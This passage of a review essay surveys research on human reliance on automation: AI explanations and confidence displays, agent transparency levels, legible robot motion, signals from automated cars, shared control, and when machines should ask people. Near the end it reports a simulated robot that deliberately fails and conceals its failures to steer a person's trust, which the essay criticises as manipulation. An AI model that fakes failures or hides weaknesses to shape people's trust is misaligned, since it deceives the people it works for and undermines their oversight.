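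Under the checking rule, a useful explanation makes checking easier. Suppose an AI picks the wrong exit from a maze 20% of the time, a check catches 90% of its errors, and a wrong answer loses a $1 bonus. Checking then saves 18 cents on average. Someone who would want 30 cents to solve the maze will accept the AI's answer unchecked. If the AI also draws its route, and the same person would want only 5 cents to follow it, checking becomes worthwhile.

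Five maze experiments with 731 people supported this account. On easy mazes, people over-relied on a simulated AI as much with explanations as without them. On harder mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance, and explanations that were easier to follow reduced it more. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them more money. They valued explanations more when the mazes were harder and when the explanations were easier to understand.

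This is good evidence that over-reliance is partly a choice, and it fits the earlier suspicion that Skitka's students checked too little because errors had no consequences for them. But a maze is an unusually favourable case, because someone can verify a proposed route just by following it and seeing whether it crosses a wall. Highlighted words in a review show what influenced the AI, but a reader still has to judge the review to know whether the AI is right. Many medical explanations have the same limitation.

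### What users think a language model knows

Language models explain their answers in fluent prose, whether or not the answers are right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with people's confidence in the same answers. People were less well calibrated than the models and overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations. Their confidence also had poorer resolution, meaning that it distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well.

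*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, reports that in these experiments, with 301 participants, longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Both gaps narrowed when Steyvers and colleagues changed the wording of explanations to reflect the models' internal confidence. This suggests that the models already had useful information about their own reliability, but their usual prose did not convey it.

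The confidence an AI expresses can also change people's confidence in their own judgements. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, which Koch describes, people's self-confidence moved towards the level the AI expressed and stayed there after the AI was gone. Immediate feedback reduced the effect but did not remove it. This could make confidence displays less useful, because people deciding whether to accept an AI's answer have to compare its likely accuracy with their own.

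Developers can also warn people about a system's weaknesses before they use it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, May 2026) tested such warnings on 418 members of the British public, using an image classifier for skin cancer. Some participants received little information about the classifier, while others saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. A final group saw both and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction. Participants then rated 15 predictions, each shown with a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced it.

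The warning had a small and inconsistent effect. The researchers compared people who received it with the low-information group, controlling for differences between participants. The groups differed in how well their trust matched the system's performance in three of six comparisons, each using a different measure of performance. Their estimates of its accuracy differed in four of six. The examples made little difference. The 15 predictions people happened to see mattered far more than the introductory information. They accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well trust matched performance, compared with about 3% for the introductory information.

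People's trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because they never learned the true diagnoses. They also rated the predictions without having to act on them, so the study cannot show whether the warning made reliance more selective. The ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy may not have measured separate things, since people's scores for the three were almost interchangeable.

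A warning may affect behaviour more when it concerns an immediate danger. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment by Khastgir and others in which people learned what automated vehicles could and could not do before using them. This increased their trust in both the more capable and the less capable vehicles, but reduced accidents in the less capable ones. Trust ratings alone would not have shown this improvement in safety.

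### The limits of a machine's self-knowledge

A display can't make reliance more selective if the machine is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. Language models differ greatly in this respect. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a test called AA-Omniscience, which asks models factual questions and lets them decline to answer. Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, the firm calculates the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. In autumn 2026, that share was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

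Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. If one guesses wrong on 59% of the other 40 and declines the rest, it will give about 24 wrong answers, or 28% of its total. If the other guesses wrong on only 4%, it will give about two, or 3% of its total. Users can therefore treat any answer from the second model as probably correct, but they need other signs to judge an answer from the first.

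The guessing rate leaves out how many questions each model answers correctly, so it doesn't show which model is more useful. It also measures only whether a model declines to answer. A model that guesses often may still have internal probabilities that separate its correct answers from its incorrect ones, as the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues suggest. In that case, developers could build a useful confidence display for it without changing its answers.

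### The pooled evidence

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The losses occurred mainly in decision tasks, and results were significantly better in content-creation tasks. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

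Neither explanations from the AI nor displays of its confidence made a significant difference to these results. The finding on explanations agrees with Bansal and colleagues, but the finding on confidence seems to conflict with the simulator results of McGuirl and Sarter. The conflict may not be real, because experiments with and without confidence displays also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. A pooled average can also hide displays that help in some settings, and this one combines informative confidence scores with uninformative ones.

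This research has other common weaknesses. Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies among the 96 papers they surveyed, and only 18 compared people's reliance with the best possible behaviour. Most tested whether people trusted a reliable system more than an unreliable one, which measures resolution but not calibration.

A later reanalysis, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, examined whether participants in the 74 studies behind the pooled results had been able to learn from experience. Most of the experiments lacked features that help people learn, such as feedback on whether their decisions were right. When participants received this feedback, AI explanations were associated with human–AI combinations that outperformed both the person and the AI alone. Without it, explanations were associated with combinations that did worse than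 the better of the two.

Feedback could plausibly have this effect, because people can't learn what a bad explanation looks like until they know which answers were wrong. But the reanalysis compares different experiments, so the feedback may not have caused the difference. The beer-review experiment shows how the pattern could mislead. Its participants received feedback and explanations and outperformed both the AI and people working alone, but those who saw only the confidence score did just as well.

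## Experiments on machines that show what they are about to do

A dependable machine can still surprise the people working with it. A warehouse robot that always fetches the right box may turn across a worker's path, and a drone may change course for a good reason its operator doesn't know. Accident investigations describe flight crews who were surprised by automation that was working as designed. All of these people need to know the machine's intent, which a confidence display wouldn't show.

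Learning about a machine's intent and reasoning can also affect reliance differently from learning about its track record. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* describes Hussein and colleagues' experiment with a simulated swarm of drones. Trust based mainly on the swarm's reliability made people rely on it more, while trust based on its transparency, meaning how much they could see of its workings, increased their correct rejections instead.

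### Three levels of transparency

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, divide what a machine can show into three levels. Take a robot that carries supplies to soldiers:

- Level 1 covers its current state, goals and proposed actions. The robot is heading for the north checkpoint and is about to turn onto the river road.
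- Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it has considered. It chose the river road because something is blocking the bridge.
- Level 3 covers the outcomes it predicts and how uncertain they are. It should arrive in 20 minutes, but mud might slow it down.

The levels follow Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which people perceive the elements of a situation, understand what they mean together and project what will happen next. Each step in Endsley's theory builds on the one before, but Chen and colleagues' levels can be used separately, so an operator with little time might need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. Level 1 includes intent in the narrow sense and the plan that a coding agent shows a programmer before it starts work.

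Chen and colleagues don't expect transparency to raise trust in every machine, because people should trust a machine less if its display reveals that it is unreliable. They also warn that reading the extra information could add to the operator's workload, although the machine can offset this by doing calculations the operator would otherwise do.

### Choosing between two plans

The best-known test of the model is *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016). Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and a software agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup for each mission. Outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intent, made the first choice wrong in three of every eight missions. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency.

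At the lowest level, people saw only the basic plan. The middle level added the agent's reasoning, such as how speed and sensor coverage had affected its choice. The highest level also showed what the agent was unsure about, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) gives the acceptance and rejection rates. The first row of the table is calculated from the reported gains, and the last column from the ratio of five right recommendations to three wrong ones.

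| Information shown | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected | Correct choices overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | about 76% | about 55% | about 68% |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% | about 80% |
| Plan, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | about 86% |

People who saw only the plan were right slightly more often than the 62.5% they would have scored by always accepting the first choice. Greater transparency made their reliance more selective, widening the gap between how often they accepted right and wrong recommendations from about 31 percentage points to 54, and then to 70. Showing the reasoning reduced both under-reliance and over-reliance, while adding information about uncertainty mainly reduced over-reliance. Response times and workload did not increase.

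These results are much better than those of most experiments on AI explanations, which may be partly due to the source of the agent's errors. People had received messages with facts relevant to the mission, so seeing the agent's reasoning could show them what it had left out. Unlike a general confidence score, a note about fog also shows people where to look.

People trusted the agent's recommendations more with full transparency than when they saw only its plan, although the agent was wrong equally often at every level of transparency. The better evidence of improved calibration is therefore that people rejected more of the wrong recommendations, not that they trusted the agent more.

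The experiment also provides little evidence about the value of showing intent by itself, since even the lowest level included the plan. A few experiments in a review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, come closer to testing this. Showing operators a drone's past, present or projected flight path improved their situation awareness. People in another experiment reported less workload when an automated wingman communicated how it meant to support them. But adding the purpose of a turn, such as avoiding a collision, to a simple robot's message did not improve its supervisors' awareness when the message already named the obstacle and the turn. They could presumably work out the purpose themselves.

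### When more information stops helping

An experiment by Julia Wright and colleagues, which Bhaskara also reviews, shows that an extra detail can undo the benefit of an explanation. Participants guided a convoy through a simulated city while an agent recommended changes of route. When the agent gave its reason, such as dense fog ahead, people accepted significantly fewer wrong recommendations. When it also gave the time of the report, such as one hour ago, they accepted more wrong ones again. A report's age is relevant, but people had to decide for themselves whether an hour-old report of fog still mattered, and the researchers thought the detail had created ambiguity.

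Uncertainty information has had mixed effects too. In an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, people watched a robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers. Adding the robot's predicted outcomes improved their understanding of what it was doing and what would happen next. Those who also saw its uncertainty did not score significantly better than people who saw less information. Unlike Mercado's participants, they had nothing to accept or reject, so they had no decision that the uncertainty information could improve.

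These experiments are hard to compare level by level because researchers displayed different information at the same level. The highest level meant uncertainty in Mercado's experiment, a time stamp in Wright's, and predicted outcomes with uncertainty in Selkowitz's. A finding that "high transparency" helps or hurts therefore means little unless the reader knows what was on the screen.

Van de Merwe and colleagues found 17 experiments in safety-critical fields and saw an overall trend towards benefits from transparency. The evidence was most promising where people responded to a machine's proposals or supervised it and could step in, and weaker where they only watched. Only two experiments found that transparency increased workload, in one case apparently because there was more text to read. However, 12 of the 17 used people who were not experts in the work being simulated, and the samples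 ranged from 10 people to 176.

Experiments with professionals have given less encouraging results for autonomous systems. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, ran three studies with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator. In the first two, displays showed the activity of local automation, such as controllers and protection systems, next to the equipment it affected. Crews performed better with these displays, and van de Merwe and colleagues add that the crews responded faster to upsets and reported less workload. In the third study, an agent carried out whole procedures and separate displays showed its activities. This study did not find the same benefits, and crews with the displays detected fewer deviations in the plant and made fewer checks.

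The third study changed both the kind of automation and the place where the information appeared, so it can't show which mattered. A controller's status next to its valve takes only a glance to read, while a separate display of an agent's progress draws the crew's attention away from the plant. If the location caused the problem, designers could move the display, but that would help less if people find it harder to follow a machine that carries out many steps.

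Competition for attention may also explain a result in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a November 2025 US Army report by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues. Twenty-four Army aviators, averaging about 2,600 flight hours, handled four cockpit-like tasks at once while a system took over some of the work when their workload was too high. In sessions where the display showed the automation's state and its reasons for acting, the aviators had a higher workload, understood the situation less well and were worse at predicting what would happen. They did not trust the system significantly more.

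Asking the aviators for consent helped more than giving them reasons. When the system suggested a takeover and let them decide, they understood the situation better and relied on the automation more appropriately than when it took over without asking. A request for consent also shows what the machine is about to do while the person can still prevent it. Vogl and colleagues recommend plain displays with voluntary handovers, and more detail on demand or in particular phases of flight. They used a simplified simulator in which the automation could take over only four familiar tasks. Pilots might need more explanation from a system that could do something unexpected.

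### Agreeing more often

A series of Australian experiments used a task similar to Mercado's, in which an aid called the Recommender advises which of two unmanned vehicles to send. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, found that high transparency helped people use the advice more accurately, decide faster and work with less workload. It did not increase the share of wrong advice they rejected. Gegoff and colleagues attribute the gains in speed and workload to icons and graphs, which people can take in faster than the text used in earlier experiments. In a related experiment, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people benefited from seeing the aid's calculations but not from seeing its confidence.

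*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) then did not replicate the gain in accuracy. The Recommender was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, it had overlooked something that affected a vehicle, such as rain, or miscalculated the effect. The high-transparency display showed the calculation as a bar graph, so people could find the mistake by comparing the graph with the map.

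In the first experiment, 73 students accepted 92% of the right recommendations with this display and 88% without it. But they were no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, only more inclined to agree. With an aid this accurate, that isn't necessarily harmful. Accepting four more of every 100 right recommendations adds 3.2 correct choices per 100 missions, and the share of wrong advice rejected would have to fall by 16 percentage points to cancel that gain. A smaller fall would be enough if accepting wrong advice did much more damage than rejecting right advice.

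Tatasciore and colleagues suspected that switching between the two displays from one mission to the next had prevented people from learning to use the fuller one. A second experiment, with 88 students, presented the displays in separate blocks. Accuracy still did not improve, although decisions were faster.

Both experiments also let people choose the fuller display, on the theory that people study information more carefully when they have asked for it. They chose it on only 41% of missions, even though it took no extra time to appear. In the first experiment, they chose it more often for missions they expected to be difficult, but not for missions where a mistake would lose them more money. Being able to choose did not make them more accurate.

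*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) gives a possible reason why people agree without checking. It separated the recommendation and the extra information, which most experiments present together. People made better and faster decisions with a recommendation, but became worse at judging whether the information was accurate. Without a recommendation, they examined the information more closely, but having more of it did not significantly improve their decisions. Removing the recommendation would therefore encourage scrutiny but lower performance, at least with an aid that is usually right.

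Attempts to pool the evidence have produced conflicting results. When Tatasciore and colleagues combined their own experiments on this task, including the unsuccessful ones, higher transparency still improved accuracy, sped up decisions, reduced workload and raised trust. Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. In a summary of a talk for TorCHI, a Toronto group for researchers and designers, Rajabiyazdi adds that different ways of applying the principle have produced contradictory results even in similar contexts. Within a single study, *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) found that performance improved substantially when the instructions explained simple features of the aid's algorithm, but not when people saw a valid confidence measure on each trial.

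Transparency has helped most when people had a definite decision to make, time to make it and knowledge that the machine lacked. It has tended to add workload when people had to read the display while doing several other tasks. When people had to retrace the machine's calculation to find its mistake, the display has sometimes just made them more willing to agree with the machine.

### Movements that reveal a goal

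Robots can also show their intent through the way they move, so people have no extra display to read. Suppose two cups stand close together on a table and a robot reaches for the left one. The most efficient path goes almost straight towards both, so someone watching can't tell which cup the robot will take until its hand is nearly there. If the hand swings a little to the left at the start, the person can tell sooner.

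*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that people often confuse. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the first part of the movement.

Their model assumes that observers expect a robot to move efficiently, so they favour the goal for which the path so far wastes the least effort. For each possible goal *G*, the waste is

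waste(*G*) = cost so far + least remaining cost to *G* − least cost from the start to *G*

If the goals seemed equally likely beforehand, the observer's belief in each is proportional to exp(−waste), which is 1 when there is no waste and falls by about 63% with each added unit of waste.

Suppose a robot starts at a cost of 2 from each of two goals and takes the direct path towards one of them. When the cost of its path so far reaches 1, the remaining cost is 1.0 to the true goal and 1.5 to the other. The waste is 0 for the true goal and 0.5 for the other, which gives weights of 1 and 0.61. The observer's belief in the true goal is therefore 1/1.61, or about 62%.

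If the robot instead exaggerates by swinging away from the other goal, its movement so far has a cost of 1.1, and the remaining cost is 1.0 to the true goal and 2.1 to the other. The waste is 0.1 for the true goal and 1.2 for the other, which gives weights of 0.90 and 0.30, so belief in the true goal rises to about 75%. The exaggeration raises the cost of the whole movement by 5%, from 2 to 2.1.

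The legibility score is the average of this belief over the whole movement, with early moments counting more because early information is more useful to a partner. Suppose that a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, the observer's belief in the true goal is 54%, 62% and 80% for the direct path, and 62%, 75% and 88% for the exaggerated one. With weights of 3, 2 and 1 for these moments, the direct path scores 61% and the exaggerated one 71%.

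Taken literally, the score rewards absurd movements. Suppose the robot wanders so far that it has already incurred a cost of 3, with 1.0 remaining to the true goal and 4.0 to the other. The whole movement will cost twice as much as necessary, but the model's estimate of the observer's belief in the true goal is 95%, because the model includes only the two listed goals. A real observer might suspect that the robot was heading somewhere else or had broken down.

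Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, limited how far a robot's path could depart from what observers expect. In their tests on people new to the robot, exaggerating the motion within this limit made the goal significantly easier to infer. Exaggerating it beyond the limit confused people and made them significantly less confident that they knew what the robot intended. Earlier experiments by Dragan and colleagues had confirmed that legibility (how easily observers can infer the goal) and predictability (how well the motion matches what they expect) can conflict, so a robot may have to give up some of one to gain the other.

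Whether it helps for a robot to exaggerate its reach depends on what its partner already knows. A person who has to pick up whichever cup the robot leaves, at the same moment, can start sooner if the reach makes the robot's choice clear early. But a person who has just asked for the left cup gains nothing from the exaggeration and may find it slow or strange. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) tested such movements in a physical task that people shared with a robot. The results suggested that the movements improved performance, made the collaboration more fluent and increased trust and comfort.

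Results from later comparisons differ on the best shape for a movement. In some, straight movements expressed intent as well as curved ones or better, depending partly on how human the robot looked. The model also requires specifying which goals the observer is considering and what the observer regards as efficient, which is simple with two cups on a table but much harder in a crowded kitchen.

### Cars that signal to pedestrians

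A pedestrian at the kerb similarly has to infer whether an approaching car will stop. Automated cars may have nobody at the wheel to nod or wave, so designers have proposed putting lights, symbols or text on the outside. De Clercq and colleagues (2019) tested several of these signals in *External Human-Machine Interfaces on Automated Vehicles*. Twenty-eight people wearing virtual-reality headsets held down a button for as long as they felt safe to cross in front of an approaching car. When the car was yielding, every type of signal made them feel safer than no signal did. They understood the word "WALK" without practice, but had to learn what the lights and symbols meant.

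Other researchers doubt that pedestrians need such signals, because a car's movement already shows them most of what they need to know. Yee Mun Lee and colleagues (2021) observed 701 encounters between road users in three European countries for *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*. Drivers seldom flashed their lights or sounded their horns, and both drivers and pedestrians rarely used hand gestures. On this view, an automated car should make its intention clear by braking early and noticeably, which is a form of legible motion. The observations show that people usually manage without explicit signals, but such signals could still help in the ambiguous cases where drivers do use them.

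Movement has another advantage as a signal, because slowing down is part of yielding, while a sign can light up on a car that isn't going to yield. Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2022), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, had 60 people cross a virtual road repeatedly in front of automated cars, some of which lit up a sign when they were yielding. People trusted the cars more with the sign than without it. When the sign then lit up on a car that did not yield, 35% of the participants walked into the road.

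They could have seen that the car was not slowing down, so this was over-reliance on a signal that had always been right before. Nobody could be hurt in the simulator, which may have made people less careful than they would be in traffic. For half of the participants, the sign normally came on one second before the car began to brake, and for the other half one second after. The early sign led people to cross sooner, as designers want, but it also prompted them to act before the car's movement could confirm the message. Even so, the later sign did not significantly reduce the share who stepped out when it was wrong.

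## Experiments on people telling machines what they want

The signs on those simulated cars carried messages only from the car to the pedestrian. A pedestrian who was just waiting for a friend could learn that a car was about to yield, but couldn't tell it to drive on. That hardly matters in an encounter that lasts a few seconds. It matters more in a longer shared task, because a machine can display its plan perfectly even when the plan isn't what the person wants.

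Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) explain in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* why coordination needs messages both ways. They define joint activity as work in which people intend to work together and each person's actions depend on the others'. Two musicians are engaged in joint activity when they play a duet, but not when they play the same piece in separate rooms. Participants must be able to predict and redirect one another's actions. They also need common ground, meaning shared knowledge, beliefs and assumptions about the task, including what each of them is trying to achieve. They have to keep testing and repairing this common ground as they work, and usually have an unspoken agreement to do so, which Klein and colleagues call the Basic Compact.

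One example is a convoy of two cars. Bob doesn't know the way home from a party, so he follows Alice, who does. If a friend arranged this and the two never confirmed it with each other, each can see what the other's car is doing but doesn't know what the other has agreed to do, so small events can break up the convoy. When Alice turns down several side streets, Bob may decide that she is lost and stop following. When Bob takes a wrong turn, Alice may decide that he now knows the way and drive off.

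Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) argue in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* that software agents and robots must reveal their intentions, interpret people's signals and accept changes to their goals. These requirements can conflict, because an agent that adapts to its operator's working style may become harder for the operator to predict. Coordination also takes time and energy, so an agent that communicates too often can be as unhelpful as one that communicates too little. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, name two basic needs: seeing what the machine is doing and will do next, and being able to redirect it easily.

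A person can direct a machine by naming the plan it should carry out. The machine can also infer the person's goal from their behaviour, or ask them what it is.

### Delegating by named plans

Miller and Parasuraman (2007) propose in *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation* that people should delegate to machines as flexibly as they delegate to one another. They model this on a sports team's playbook. A coach calls a play by name, and the players, who have all learned it, work out the details on the field.

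In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller describes a prototype for planning missions with unmanned aircraft. The user first picks a play such as "Airfield Denial". The software defines what each play involves, so the user doesn't have to explain that the aircraft must fly in, attack and fly out, but must supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The user can then specify the aircraft, the formation and much else, or press "Finish Plan" and leave the rest to an automated planner. The planner fills in the missing steps or reports that it can't, for example because the target is too far away for the available fuel. A plan for several aircraft can take as few as five selections.

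Miller distinguishes between delegating a goal and delegating a plan. A robot given the goal of reaching a checkpoint by noon may take any road. If it is given a plan to take the river road, it should follow that road whatever the outcome, or report that it can't. People can also tell a machine what to include, what to avoid, or how to rank outcomes. The prototype accepted plans and required details, but not yet goals or prohibitions. A user could therefore give it a plan that it carried out perfectly and still not get the result they wanted.

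Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005), in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, tested a simple playbook in three experiments. Participants supervised up to eight simulated robots that tried to capture an opponent's flag. The playbook raised the success rate and shortened missions when the opponent switched unpredictably between attack and defence. People performed better when they could both call plays and steer robots by hand, although this slightly increased their workload. In the third experiment, flexible interfaces improved performance with four robots but not with eight, possibly because deciding how much to specify added work when people already had more robots to supervise.

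### Inferring a goal from a joystick

A playbook requires the person to put the goal into words or menu choices, but someone steering a robot arm towards a cup reveals the goal just by moving the joystick. In shared control, a person and a machine steer together, and the machine infers the goal from the person's movements. The reasoning is the same as in legible motion, except that the robot is now the observer.

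The system assigns a probability to each possible goal and updates it as the person steers. Suppose a left cup and a right cup start out equally likely, and each push of the joystick wastes one unit of effort if the person wants the right cup but none if they want the left. The probability of the left cup rises to 73% after the first push and 88% after the second.

Many systems wait until one goal is likely enough and only then start to help. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, developed a method that helps from the start. It chooses the movement that minimises

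expected remaining cost = sum over all goals of (probability of the goal × remaining cost to reach it)

If both cups are straight ahead, moving forward brings the robot's hand closer to either one, so the robot can help before it can tell which cup the person wants. If the hand is midway between the cups, no movement brings it closer to both, so the robot waits for more evidence. As one goal becomes more likely, the robot gives it more weight and the help becomes more specific.

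Ten people with experience in robotics used both methods to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster and moved the joystick less with immediate help, but they felt less in control. They tended to prefer the method that waited, although not by a statistically significant margin in so small a group. One participant admitted working a little faster with immediate help but added, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". Some of those who preferred the method that waited kept steering against the robot's movements.

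People's preference changed in a harder task. Twenty-two people tried to position a fork above one of three bites of food, using a joystick that controlled only two of the arm's six directions of movement at a time. They used four methods: unaided control, help after waiting, immediate help and full automation. Help after waiting was not significantly better than unaided control in success rate or speed. For 69% of the time, the system's estimate of the goal was too uncertain for it to help, and the hardest part, turning the fork to point downwards, came at the beginning. Immediate help was faster and more successful than both. People again felt less in control with immediate help than with help after waiting, but this time they ranked it higher.

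Full automation was the fastest method and took the least effort, yet people tended to prefer unaided control. The robot chose the bite under full automation, and one participant complained that "it did not account for the marshmallow I wanted", so the experiment can't separate a dislike of losing control from annoyance at getting the wrong food. People were also more likely to blame the machine than themselves. Five of the eight who failed to get a bite under full automation commented on the algorithm's failure, while only two of the 19 who failed at least once with unaided control commented on their own performance.

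A machine can infer a person's goal only if that goal is on its list of possible goals. When the camera slightly misjudged a bite's position, people tried to correct the fork's position, but the immediate-help method kept pulling it back to the wrong place. The method treated the correction as evidence about which bite the person wanted, because it could not represent the possibility that the bite was somewhere else.

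### When a machine should ask

An AI agent that works from a written request may have no continuous stream of joystick movements to interpret, so it has more reason to ask. A question is worthwhile if

lowest expected loss without asking > cost of interrupting + expected loss after the answer

This is the checking rule with the roles reversed, because the machine decides whether to check with the person. Suppose someone tells an agent to "get rid of last year's reports". The agent estimates an 80% chance that the person wants the files deleted and a 20% chance that they want them archived. Deleting files the person wanted to keep would create 300 minutes of work for them. Archiving files they wanted deleted would create 5 minutes of work, and answering a question would take 2 minutes.

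| Choice | Calculation | Expected loss in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Delete without asking | 0.2 × 300 | 60 |
| Archive without asking | 0.8 × 5 | 4 |
| Ask and get a reliable answer | 2 | 2 |
| Ask and get an answer that is wrong 10% of the time | 2 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 5 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 300 | 8.4 |

If the agent can expect a reliable answer, it should ask. If the person is in a meeting and an interruption would take 10 minutes of their time, it should archive the files and tell them later. In either case, it should not just act on the more likely interpretation, because wrongly deleting files does much more damage than wrongly archiving them.

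The last row shows what happens if people answer carelessly, as they may after approving a long series of harmless requests. An agent that trusted such answers would do worse than one that archived the files without asking. An agent that allowed for the carelessness would archive the files even if told to delete them, so asking would waste two minutes.

The rule also depends on the accuracy of the machine's probability estimates. If the machine wrongly put the chance that the person wanted deletion at 99.9%, deleting would appear to lose only 0.3 minutes on average, so it would delete without asking. Overconfidence therefore makes the machine both more likely to act on a wrong guess and less likely to reveal that it is guessing.

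Javdani and colleagues' method never asks users what their goal is. To keep the calculation fast enough for live control, it assumes that the goal will become clear at the next moment, so there is no reason to interrupt users for information. Javdani and colleagues argue that the joystick provides information anyway, and cite earlier work suggesting that people find it frustrating when a machine treats them as a source of answers.

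In a request for consent, the machine proposes one action and waits for a yes or no. *Teammates Instead of Tools* compared four arrangements: manual control, advice, action with the person's consent, and action unless the person vetoed it. Participants rated consent the most effective. One participant liked having the choice already filled in, which saved time and attention, but felt rushed when the machine would act unless vetoed. This fits the finding that Army aviators understood the situation better when the automation asked before taking over. But a request for consent is weaker than an open question because it shows the person only one interpretation and relies on them to notice if it is wrong.

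### Robots that plan around a person's trust

People also communicate through what they allow a machine to do. Someone who stops a robot from picking up a wine glass reveals something about how much they trust the robot, which it can use to choose its next action.

In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis, Soh, Hsu and Srinivasa had people clear a table with a robot. The robot reached for one object at a time, and the person either let it continue or picked up the object themselves. The table shows the team's points. The last column, calculated from those points, gives the chance of success above which letting the robot continue is better than stepping in.

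| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person steps in | Break-even chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Can of fish | 2 | −4 | 0 | 67% |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 | 75% |

Someone who thinks the robot succeeds 70% of the time should therefore let it take the bottles and the can but not the glass. The robot can't observe the person's trust, so it keeps a probability for each level of trust, from 1 to 7, and updates these probabilities when the person intervenes or chooses not to. A model fitted to data from 222 people predicts how success and failure change trust. The robot then chooses the sequence of actions with the highest expected total.

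The trust-aware robot planned to start with the three bottles, where people had little reason to interfere, and leave the glass until last. A comparison robot that ignored changes in trust started with the glass, the most valuable object. Both robots always succeeded, so every intervention was a case of under-reliance. Among 201 people who worked with videos of the robot, those with the trust-aware robot intervened 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. In a test with a real robot and 20 people, the reductions were 100% and 71%. Teams with the trust-aware robot scored significantly more points in both experiments.

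Average trust did not differ significantly between the groups, so the benefit seems to have come from the robot reaching for the glass after trust had risen. A fixed instruction to move the safest objects first would have produced the same order, so the experiments don't show that a robot needs a model of trust to get this benefit. The model should be more useful when people start with different levels of trust, or when the robot is unreliable. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) applies a similar model to a robot that meets incidents as it travels, and infers trust from whether the person takes over.

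Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot that dropped the glass 90% of the time and could also fail on purpose. It began with the can to find out how much the simulated person trusted it. If the person let it continue, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles so that the person would step in when it reached for the glass. Over 10,000 runs, all with simulated people, this robot scored better than one that tried to maximise trust, averaging −1.36 points compared with −1.65.

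### When building trust becomes manipulation

A robot that chooses its actions partly for their effect on a person's beliefs could manipulate that person. Chen and colleagues assume that people won't expect the robot to deceive them, because the person and the robot both want the table cleared. People who don't expect deception are easier to mislead, and the robot does deceive them when it pretends to be unable to lift a bottle.

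Starting with the bottles is easier to defend. In the experiments the robot could lift both the bottles and the glass, so people's greater willingness to rely on it was justified. But success with a plastic bottle is weak evidence that a robot can handle a wine glass. The same sequence would lead people to over-rely on a robot that was good with bottles and bad with glasses, unless its objective penalised breakages.

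The simulated trust-maximising robot shows how the wrong objective leads to concealment. It reached for the glass first, partly because people were most likely to step in at that point, and if they did, they wouldn't see it fail. A company that rewarded a product for keeping users' trust could unintentionally get similar behaviour.

One test of such tactics is whether they would still work if the robot announced them. If a robot said that it was starting with the bottles to let people see how it performed, they would learn just as much. But a deliberate failure stops working once people know that it is deliberate. It is also unnecessary for a robot with a voice or a screen, which could just warn people that it often drops glasses. Chen and colleagues considered deliberate failure partly because their robot arm couldn't speak.

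Honest communication only partly resolves the objection, because a machine can still influence people by choosing which true things to show them. The test is whether people's trust becomes better calibrated, and higher trust or fewer interventions alone don't establish that.

### Communication in mixed teams

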